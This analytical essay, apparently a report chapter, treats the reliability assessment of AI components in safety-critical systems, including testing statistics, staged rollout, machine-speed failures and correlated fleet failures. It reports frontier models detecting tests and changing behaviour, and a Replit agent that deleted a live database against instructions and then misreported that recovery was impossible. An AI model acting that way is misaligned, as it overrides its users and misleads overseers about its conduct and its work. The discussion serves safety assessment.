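The last figure comes from aviation rules, under which no catastrophic failure should be expected during the working life of all aircraft of one type. Showing this would take a thousand aircraft 340 years of continuous flight, or a single aircraft 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate about 115,000 years for a single aircraft because they set a weaker requirement. They note that, with no other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing.

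Testing can feasibly support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, but even a good system can easily fail the test. A shutdown that really fails 1 time in 20,000, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about 1 time in 285,000. One failure raises the number of tests required to about 47,000. If the developers retrain the AI to remove that failure, they have a new component and, strictly, must start the tests again from zero.

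These numbers are also valid only if the tests are a random sample of the demands the component will face in service and someone can reliably tell whether it passed each one. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the usual benchmarks for AI systems do not meet this standard. They also warn that in driving, new strange and difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as testers collect more of them.

Tests may not be independent of each other either. Thirty upsets simulated with the same contaminated raw material are closer to one test than to thirty. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

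Records from real operation avoid some of these problems, but they often lack detail. A log might record that a monitor made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not which were false alarms and which were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

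A valve cannot detect that it is being tested, but AISI reports that frontier models are increasingly able to do so and to adjust their behaviour. Thirty thousand passes by such a model may therefore be good evidence of how it behaves in tests but only weak evidence of how it will run the plant.

### What prior evidence can add

Airliners have an excellent safety record, so testing cannot be the whole basis for trusting them. Regulators also examine an airliner's design and how the manufacturer built it, which gives them reason to expect few faults before the first test. Bayesian inference is a mathematical method for combining such expectations with test results. The assessor assigns an initial probability to each possible failure rate and revises these probabilities as results come in. The initial probabilities are together called the prior.

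The prior is the weak point because few people can justify a precise probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that this software has no faults". It then uses the prior that gives the worst answer among all those consistent with the statement.

If we start from that 90% and the software then passes 1,000 tests, the worst case is now a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,400 demands. Such a fault could easily have stayed hidden in those tests and could easily appear in the next 1,000. Even so, the chance of passing the next 1,000 is at least 97%, compared with about 50% without the prior evidence.

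The 90% confidence is hard to justify for AI. With conventional software, it comes from reading the design, which an assessor can't do with an opaque component. Hardly anyone would claim that a large neural network works correctly on every input. An assessor can make a weaker claim, such as 80% confidence in a modest failure rate, but that shortens the testing less. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that the prior evidence would have to be very strong. Part of its solution is to guard the vehicle's machine learning with conventional safety subsystems.

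Conventional assessment can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, and argue that risk figures should include the chance that the assessment itself is mistaken. Strigini (2025) illustrated the effect at a workshop. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but 10% turn out far worse, with one accident in 100 flights. A passenger on a brand-new model then accepts a risk of about

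0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. The 10% of doubt accounts for almost all of it.

Safe flights reduce that doubt quickly. If those two kinds of airliner are the only possibilities, 500 flights without an accident lower the risk of one on the next flight to about 1 in 135,000, since a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. But collecting this evidence is dangerous, because before the first flight, the chance of at least one accident in the 500 is nearly 10%.

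### Building confidence in stages

One response is to expand the system's use slowly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new type of system in stages, keeping the risk acceptable at each stage and using safe operation to support the case for the next.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an aircraft type may need a billion safe hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. They estimate that, given strong prior confidence, a run of failure-free hours supports a prediction of about ten times as many more, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would cover the first year. That year's experience then supports the prediction for the second, when more aircraft are flying, and so on.

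Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage. Koopman also rejects the method when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, without justified confidence beforehand.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that a developer may be unable to prove before release that a car that depends on machine learning is safe enough. They would allow release if the *expected* level of safety is acceptable, even though the true level might be worse, as long as the developer can be trusted to reduce the uncertainty aggressively once the cars are on the road.

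How well this suits the reactor depends on what the company can learn without an explosion. It can track upsets and missed alarms, which are frequent enough to be informative. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of tracking for lesser safety claims, such as whether a driverless car keeps one metre away from pedestrians, because violations reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. The company could also run the AI for a year with its outputs disconnected and compare them with the old controller's actions. This adds no risk, although it can't show how the process would have responded to the AI's commands.

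If the only informative event is the catastrophe itself, a small first stage makes an early disaster less likely but no less severe.

### The old system as evidence for the new one

A company that replaces an existing protection has another source of prior evidence, which is the record of the protection it replaces. This is the case that Littlewood and colleagues analysed. Their worst-case formula from the first section, for an old failure probability *p* and confidence *c* that the new system is no worse, simplifies to

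1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

Take a shutdown much better than the reactor's, which fails 1 time in 10,000, and let the assessor be 99% sure that an AI-based replacement is no worse. Then

1 − 0.9999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0101

The expected failure probability is about 1 in 100, a hundred times the old value. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the replacement is worse than the old system, because it might then fail every time. This doubt matters less when the old system was less reliable. For the reactor's own shutdown, which fails 1 time in 100, the same 99% confidence only doubled the accident rate.

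A system that always fails is also very easy to detect. The next table uses the same *p* and *c* to show the worst case that remains after the replacement passes a number of realistic tests.

| Tests passed | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 99 |
| 1 | about 1 in 380 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | about 1 in 7,300 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 9,600 |

Passing one test rules out a system that always fails. After ten passes, the most damaging remaining possibility is a system that fails about 1 time in 11, and after 1,000 passes it is one that fails about 1 time in 900. The alarming result before testing is therefore real but easy to improve, and a company has little excuse for installing an AI replacement without a few hundred realistic tests.

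The figure never falls below 1 in 10,000, however many tests the replacement passes, because a replacement that is no worse than the old system may be exactly as bad. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs some reason to think that the old system might have had no faults. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 1 time in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 passed tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of being perfect, the bound drops to about 1 in 27,000. Giving it that chance may be reasonable for a short, simple program, but is much less reasonable when the old system is itself a neural network, which will become the usual case as companies replace one AI with another.

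Doubt about the old system also matters. An assessor may be certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, but only 99% sure that the old one failed at most 1 time in 1,000. Before any testing, that assessor must still allow for the new system failing about 1 time in 90.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one, giving it the same prior and then updating on its tests can produce too optimistic a result, because an improvement can remove the obvious failures and leave the ones that tests are bad at finding. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail every time. With that prior, one passed test would prove the new system perfect. But the improvement may have turned a system that always fails into one that fails 1 time in 1,000, which would probably pass 100 tests in a row. In that case, the true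 expected failure probability after 100 passes is about 1 in 2,100, while the old prior gives zero.

All of this depends on the grounds for *c*, and Salako and colleagues list several possible ones. The manufacturer may have built the new system by a method with a better record, although a good method occasionally produces a bad product. Or the new system may be the old one with known defects removed. Repairs sometimes introduce new defects, and the assessor can estimate how often this happens from past repairs.

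These grounds are weaker for AI. A programmer who corrects one line can usually show that the rest of the program is unchanged. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the old and new versions may have little in common beyond their name and purpose. An assessor could still compare the two on thousands of recorded upsets, which would often provide good evidence, but with the usual limits of testing. A *c* of 0.99 based on that comparison deserves less trust than one based on an understood repair.

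### When the surroundings or the software change

According to Salako and colleagues, the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They find this too strict because a small change seldom ruins a system's reliability. The old record therefore still has some value as evidence, though it is hard to say how much. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had already extended conservative Bayesian inference to new versions of a driverless vehicle and to new environments.

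In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao quantify a change of environment. They consider a driverless vehicle that has operated through the winter in one city and will now operate on the same streets in summer. In their example, dangerous situations make up 14% of those it encounters in winter and 9% in summer. They therefore assume 90% confidence that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations.

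The assessor wants to show that the component fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, and with no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84% confident of this. Adding 1,000 earlier winter situations without a failure raises that confidence to about 90%. In this example, the 1,000 winter results replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer really is easier than winter.

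An exchange rate of about eight to one is useful but modest, and it applies to a favourable case, in which the vehicle moved to conditions that were probably easier and its software stayed the same. A company that moves the reactor's AI controller to a plant with dirtier raw materials could not assume 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, though for AI these are likely to be more common than changes of setting.

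### How repeated comparisons drift

No test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, so even a careful comparison has to allow some margin. Standard statistical calculations show that reliably detecting a 10% difference takes well over 1,000 failures of each version. For a shutdown that fails 1 time in 100, that means more than 100,000 tests of each. A regulator might therefore reasonably accept a new version whose failure rate could be up to 10% higher than the last version's.

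Suppose the company uses the whole allowance at each of five upgrades, and compares each version only with the one before. The failure rate ends at

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.61

times its original value. The reactor's shutdown now fails 1.61 times in 100, and an explosion that was due once in 10,000 years is due once in about 6,200. After ten upgrades it would be once in about 3,900 years. Every comparison was honest, and every version passed.

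Confidence also falls with repeated upgrades. If the assessor is 99% sure at each of the five upgrades that the new version is no worse than the last, there may be a 5% chance that at least one of those judgements was wrong. For the shutdown that originally failed 1 time in 10,000, the worst-case failure rate before testing rises from about 1 in 100 after one upgrade to about 1 in 20 after five. Tests and safe operation between upgrades would lower it again, but only if they involve the version now in use.

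Upgrades can also make a system better, and over many versions the gains may outweigh the losses. Drift is most likely where the company is upgrading for another reason, such as to cut costs or raise output, and treats the safety comparison as just a test to pass. A simple remedy, in principle, is for the company to compare every new version with the original baseline as well as with its predecessor, or for the regulator to set an absolute limit on the failure rate. Comparing with the original is possible only if somebody has kept the old system, or good enough records of it, and AI models often go out of use within a year or two.

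### When nobody needs to understand the component

Engineers who would rather guard against AI failures than trust the AI argue that nobody has to prove much about it if an independent shutdown system prevents an explosion.

At the reactor, the operator and the shutdown together fail on 1 upset in 1,000. To keep explosions to one in 10,000 years, the company has to show that the AI controller allows no more than one upset every ten years. By the 3/*p* rule, 30 reactor-years without an upset would show that with 95% confidence, and a company with 100 reactors could collect them in less than four months. If an upset or two occurs in that time, the trial takes somewhat longer. If the AI were the only protection, the same company would need 30,000 reactor-years without an explosion, or 300 years of operation. With the operator and the shutdown in place, the company can test the AI in a thousandth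 of the operating time, without looking inside the network.

A similar answer works when a conventional tool can check the AI's output. Suppose an AI proposes a new recipe for the reactor, and a well-tested simulator confirms that the temperature stays within bounds. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if a verified tool accepts such a design, how the AI arrived at it does not matter. They add that a very original design may fall outside what the tool can analyse. An AI that searches thousands of recipes for the best simulated result may also settle on one that the simulator gets wrong, so the checks should include some that the search never used.

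The answer depends on conditions that the reactor only partly meets. The guard has to measure danger without the AI's help, and engineers have to understand how the guard works, or they will have the same problem with the guard as with the AI. The figure of 1 in 1,000 also has to hold for the upsets that the AI causes, and nobody can predict those from the design of a neural network. The company can check whether the figure holds by simulating the upsets that occur during the trial and testing the shutdown on each, but it will have few to test because the AI is performing well.

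Many uses of AI have no such guard. No simple instrument can check whether a diagnosis is right or whether an intelligence summary has left out the important fact. In these cases, the evidence has to be about the AI itself. Without prior understanding of the AI, realistic testing can support a claim of perhaps 1 failure in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this may be adequate where a failure does limited harm. But if a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and a single failure could kill thousands of people, it would need far stronger evidence than testing can supply.

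## Speed and scale

A system that makes 100,000 decisions a year makes one about every five minutes, so a person could in principle check each one. Many AI systems act much faster, which can leave the protective layers too little time to work. A company can also run thousands of copies of the same system, which gives people more to check and lets a single fault reach many places at once.

### How much time a protection has

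A protective layer works only if it finishes its job before the harm happens:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The reactor vessel normally runs at 150°C and has a limit of 200°C. Its emergency cooling takes two minutes to work, so the operator has to start it at least two minutes before the vessel would reach that limit.

| Temperature rise | Time from 150°C to 200°C | Time left to notice and decide |
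|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees a minute | 25 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 5 degrees a minute | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20 degrees a minute | 2.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 30 degrees a minute | 1 minute 40 seconds | none |

So the operator's rate of 1 missed alarm in 10 must depend on how much time there is to respond. Someone who achieves that rate with eight minutes to think may catch very few alarms with 30 seconds, and in the last row even a perfect operator can't help.

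AI can change either side of the inequality. An AI controller that runs the process hotter to raise output shortens the time to harm. One that detects a failing pump 20 minutes before the temperature starts to rise gives the operator 20 more minutes to respond.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented cases of machines doing damage faster than people could respond come from financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

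| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini's price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

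The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Part of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passing the same contracts back and forth, so high volume was a less reliable sign than usual that many people wanted to buy. In the 15 seconds before the halt, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. As volume rose, the program sold faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

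During those last 15 seconds the price was falling by almost 7% a minute. At that rate, it would have dropped more than 3% further while a supervisor took 30 seconds to notice the fall, judge that something was wrong and stop trading. The panic also spread to individual shares, a few of which sold for a penny.

People still argue about what caused the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded much as they had on the previous three days. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his deceptive orders had contributed to the crash. If the study is right, most of the trading programs involved were behaving as usual, and testing each firm's program separately would not have revealed the danger.

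### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's disaster two years later was simpler because it started inside one firm. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight, a large American stockbroker, stopped using code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to market until a counter showed that the whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old code. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

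When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started running Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept trading. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost over $460 million.

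That is almost 1,500 trades a second, and on average about $150 million of unwanted positions a minute. The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, so Knight probably passed it in about a second. But nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and sent no alerts.

Knight's staff had an hour and a half to act before the harm began. At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending them emails that named the error, 97 in all. Knight had never designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading started, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still running. In one attempt, the team removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

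Neither case involved modern AI. The programs followed fixed rules, and an engineer could afterwards identify the line of code or setting responsible, so the cases can't show whether AI traders would make more or fewer mistakes. But they show that a firm can have monitoring, limits and competent staff and still fail to control a process that runs at machine speed. The SEC warned in general terms that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

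AI brings machine speed to work that used to go at human speed, such as writing software, answering customers or moving money between accounts. Current AI may be no faster than the machines of 2010, since a large language model often takes seconds to answer and a high-frequency trading program takes far less time.

### Halts that work at machine speed

The flash crash also triggered a protection that was fast enough. The training organisation IFM (2011) describes how the exchange's software put the E-mini into a reserve state for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade. The rule depended only on prices and orders, much as the reactor's shutdown depends only on temperature, so nobody had to work out what was happening first.

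A pause gives people time to look at prices and offer to buy. After 2010, American regulators added automatic limits on how far a single share's price can move in a few minutes, and tightened the rules that halt the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes in most cases. This happened four times in March 2020.

Knight's case shows that a market-wide halt does not replace one inside each firm. Prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% during those 45 minutes, but the market as a whole was hardly affected, and Knight was still ruined as an independent company. The simplest internal check, which the SEC names, compares the orders leaving the system with those that entered it. Knight's system took in 212 orders and sent out millions, so such a check could have stopped the trading in the first seconds.

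Halts can also make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed the share market for the day if it fell 7%. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. On 24 August 2015 the American limits triggered more than 1,200 halts in individual shares and funds, and traders then struggled to price the funds whose shares had stopped trading.

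Closing a market for an afternoon is nearly safe, but a hospital's network has no similar safe state, and neither does a government that has only minutes to decide how to respond to a missile warning.

### AI traders that may all act alike

Financial authorities worry more about many programs reacting in the same way than about one runaway program. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, as Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reported. The Bank of England published similar concerns that April. It reasoned that firms using similar models and data are more likely to hold similar positions, and so to sell together, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. The Bank also thought AI could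 reduce herding by improving risk management and tailoring strategies to each investor.

For now, this is mostly a forecast. In October 2025, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, saw no systemic risk yet from AI in markets. In June 2026, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she added that this could change quickly, and that having a person approve everything AI agents do "is unlikely to be realistic".

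The warnings had become more specific by November 2026. Hall described agents that might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank's policy committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). In the same month, Barr raised the problem of traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

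Barr also warned that agents could move customers' deposits faster than a bank can respond. The time condition applies here too, with the bank's staff as the operator. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons such a run is unlikely any time soon. Fast runs can also happen without AI. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023.

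The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it would test for herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Breeden describes simulations, run with the German central bank and others, to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. She also raises the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

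### Perrow and the cost of more safeguards

A kill switch is one more part, and more parts can mean more ways to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island accident. He sorts systems by their complexity and their coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance passes quickly from one part to the next, with no slack to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts anything else.

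Perrow thought that systems with both properties, including nuclear power stations and chemical plants, would eventually have a serious accident however well people ran them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. He also doubted that one organisation could both give people on the spot the freedom to improvise, which complexity requires, and keep the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

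He objects that each safeguard adds parts and connections. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the designers added metal plates as an extra safety measure. In 1966 a piece of one came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The argument of Salako and colleagues for adding a monitor still holds, because it excludes additions that cause new demands, as the plate at Fermi did. But Perrow gives a reason to doubt that engineers will always know whether a new part meets the argument's conditions. A burst disc on the reactor vessel probably meets them. This is much less clear for a second AI that reads the same data as the first, shares a network with it and sends it messages.

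### Organisations that seem to escape the theory

The main reply came from Berkeley researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations that had fewer accidents than expected, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations.

On an aircraft carrier, planes land and take off within seconds of each other on a small, crowded deck, and much of the crew is young and changes often. The researchers found that routine work followed a strict hierarchy, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. People checked each other's work, trained constantly, and could report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. If that is right, one organisation can both centralise control and improvise, and Perrow's dilemma is less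 severe than he thought.

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues criticised both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argued that Perrow offers no good way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call an accident normal after it has happened. They also argued that some of the reliable organisations may not be tightly coupled. Air traffic control keeps aircraft miles apart so that there is time to correct an error before it causes harm, and an aircraft carrier can wave off a landing aircraft and have it try again.

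That criticism suggests building in slack, which a company gives up if it uses AI to run everything faster. The Berkeley findings also depend on people who have practised for years with equipment that changes slowly and who have at least a few seconds to act. People will struggle to build up that experience if their company replaces its AI model several times in a few years.

Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). They argue that today's AI systems are already complex, and that as AI spreads, different algorithms will interact directly, which will couple them tightly. They conclude that a normal accident will eventually occur.

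The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, because people know so little about how large networks work inside. The second half predicts what companies will choose to do. A chatbot is loosely coupled if a person reads its answers and decides whether to use them, but the same model is tightly coupled if its output directly opens a valve or starts another agent. The essay also gives no accident rate, and an accident that is certain "eventually" could come next year or in a thousand years. The argument works better against the strong form of the claim than against the weak one, since an engineer can keep the coupling loose in any particular plant.

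### More work for the same reviewers

Scale matters even when systems are neither connected nor fast. Doubling the amount of work at the same error rate doubles the number of errors. Reviewers may also check the work less well because there is more of it.

Suppose engineers at the reactor's company write 100 changes to its recipes a year, 1 in 100 is dangerous, and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those. One dangerous change gets through every ten years. With AI, the engineers produce 300 changes a year that are exactly as good. If the hurried reviewer now catches only seven in ten, then

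300 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.9 dangerous changes a year

get through, nine times as many as before. To break even, the AI's changes would have to be nine times less likely to be dangerous.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a similar case at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its technology chief told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests involved AI.

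The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share with no human review grew from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many pull requests went in without one. The share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals with no comment. As human review declined, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

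The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, but each developer made about 1.8 times as many changes, so the number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. A customer who suffers from each bad change would therefore see more of them.

He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure that misses defects nobody has found yet and outages that developers fixed another way. They also call the company close to an ideal setting for AI, with unlimited budgets and many new projects. So the data rule out little beyond a sudden drop in quality there. If the automated reviewers share blind spots with the AI that writes the code, as the evidence on correlated errors suggests they might, the defects they miss could take years to appear.

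### Outages involving coding agents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. The agent deleted his live database, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents experiment on from the ones customers depend on.

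In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a larger case at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their costs. Kiro deleted the system's environment to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in one region of China. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says an engineer had given the tool wider permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

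Amazon has a point, because people also delete live databases by mistake, but its explanation doesn't help the case for AI much. A person about to delete a customer's system usually hesitates, and often has to ask a colleague. That pause was a safeguard, although nobody had listed it as one. Amazon has since restored it by requiring a second person to approve changes of this kind.

Both outages did little damage compared with an explosion. They are evidence that agents can fail in this way, but nobody can calculate a failure rate per task without knowing how many tasks went well.

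### A thousand reactors and one model

Using copies of one AI model at many sites adds a danger that totals and averages don't show, because all the copies can fail at once. Imagine two groups of 1,000 reactors in which each reactor explodes on average once in 10,000 years, so each group averages one explosion every 10 years. In the first group, the explosions are independent. In the second, every reactor depends entirely on the same AI model, and about once in 10,000 years a fault in the model destroys all 1,000 reactors together.

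| | Independent plants | Plants that share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected explosions a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any explosion in a year | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of 40 years without an explosion | 1.8% | 99.6% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 in one year | practically zero | 0.01% |

Both groups have the same expected number of explosions. By the figures in the first section, each explosion would kill 50 people, so the first group loses 50 people about once every ten years. Over 40 years, the second group will almost certainly have no explosions, but it has a 0.4% chance of losing 50,000 people at once. A regulator who compared their accident statistics would choose the second group.

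The old protections make this extreme case far milder if the faulty model can only cause an upset and each plant keeps its own independent operator and shutdown. If all 1,000 plants have an upset on the same morning, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding, so the expected number of explosions is one. There is a 37% chance of no explosions and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than five.

They do so only while they are separate at each site. If the same model also advises the operators and leads all 1,000 to dismiss the alarm as false, only the shutdowns can prevent explosions, and the expected number of explosions is ten. If the shutdowns also run through that model, the company loses every plant.

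### Fleets that stop together

Driverless taxis are the most visible example of many machines running the same software. Waymo, which operates the largest American fleet, recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 because a software fault could cause them to drive into gates and chains across a road. In December it recalled more than 3,000 because another fault sometimes caused them to drive past stopped school buses. Every car in the fleet had this fault, whereas a human driver's failure to stop for school buses is limited to that driver.

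On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human at the company to confirm it is safe to go. This works well when one light fails, but with hundreds out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars sat waiting in the road. Waymo suspended the service. It said afterwards that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, which suggests that the software could mostly handle them and that the delays came from waiting for staff to respond.

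A state that is safe for a single machine may not be safe for a fleet. Stopping is a safe state for one car, but a hundred cars that stop at the same time can block a street that an ambulance needs.

Similar trouble continued in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). These incidents don't show how often the cars crash. The pauses were partly a success, because Waymo could take every car off the freeway with one decision, before anyone was hurt.

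The worst example so far of a fast, widespread software failure had little to do with AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which is quick for a human organisation. By then the update had disabled more than 100,000 computers a minute on average. Less than 1% of all Windows computers crashed, but they belonged to organisations that buy good security software, such as airlines and hospitals.

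### Keeping a fault from reaching every copy

Software companies have long known about this danger and have standard ways to limit it, such as staged release, in which every update goes to a few machines first. CrowdStrike did not use staged release for the type of file that failed until after the failure.

Staging catches common faults well. If the reactor company runs a new model at ten of its plants for a month, those plants will complete about 417 batches. A fault that causes an upset in 1 batch in 100 has a 98% chance of appearing during the trial, and one that causes an upset in 1 batch in 10,000 has a 4% chance. A rare fault that occurs at random will hit plants one at a time. Faults that hit every plant at once usually need a shared trigger, such as a date, a power cut or an unusual shipment from a common supplier, and if the trigger doesn't occur during the trial, the trial won't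 reveal the fault. Knight released its software in stages over several days, and each stage looked fine because the orders that would trigger the fault were not due until 1 August.

Rollback, which means returning to the previous version when the new one fails, is the natural second line of defence, but both cases show its limits. Knight's rollback spread the fault to seven more servers because the version it restored was worse. CrowdStrike's rollback stopped new crashes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A company needs to practise rollbacks before relying on them.

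A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time, which gives slower protections time to act. If the reactor's AI can change the cooling by at most 1% a minute, a wrong decision takes minutes to become dangerous, so the operator can intervene. However, the limit also slows correct decisions in an emergency. One solution is to limit only changes that make the process hotter and let the AI cool it at any speed.

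Companies can also buy models from several suppliers. If four different models each run 250 of the 1,000 reactors, and each model has a disastrous fault once in 10,000 years, the expected number of explosions doesn't change. A mass accident becomes four times as likely, at 4 in 10,000 a year, but it destroys 250 plants instead of 1,000. This is better if losing all 1,000 plants is more than four times as bad as losing 250, for example because the plants make a medicine that nobody else can supply. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the protection will be smaller in practice.

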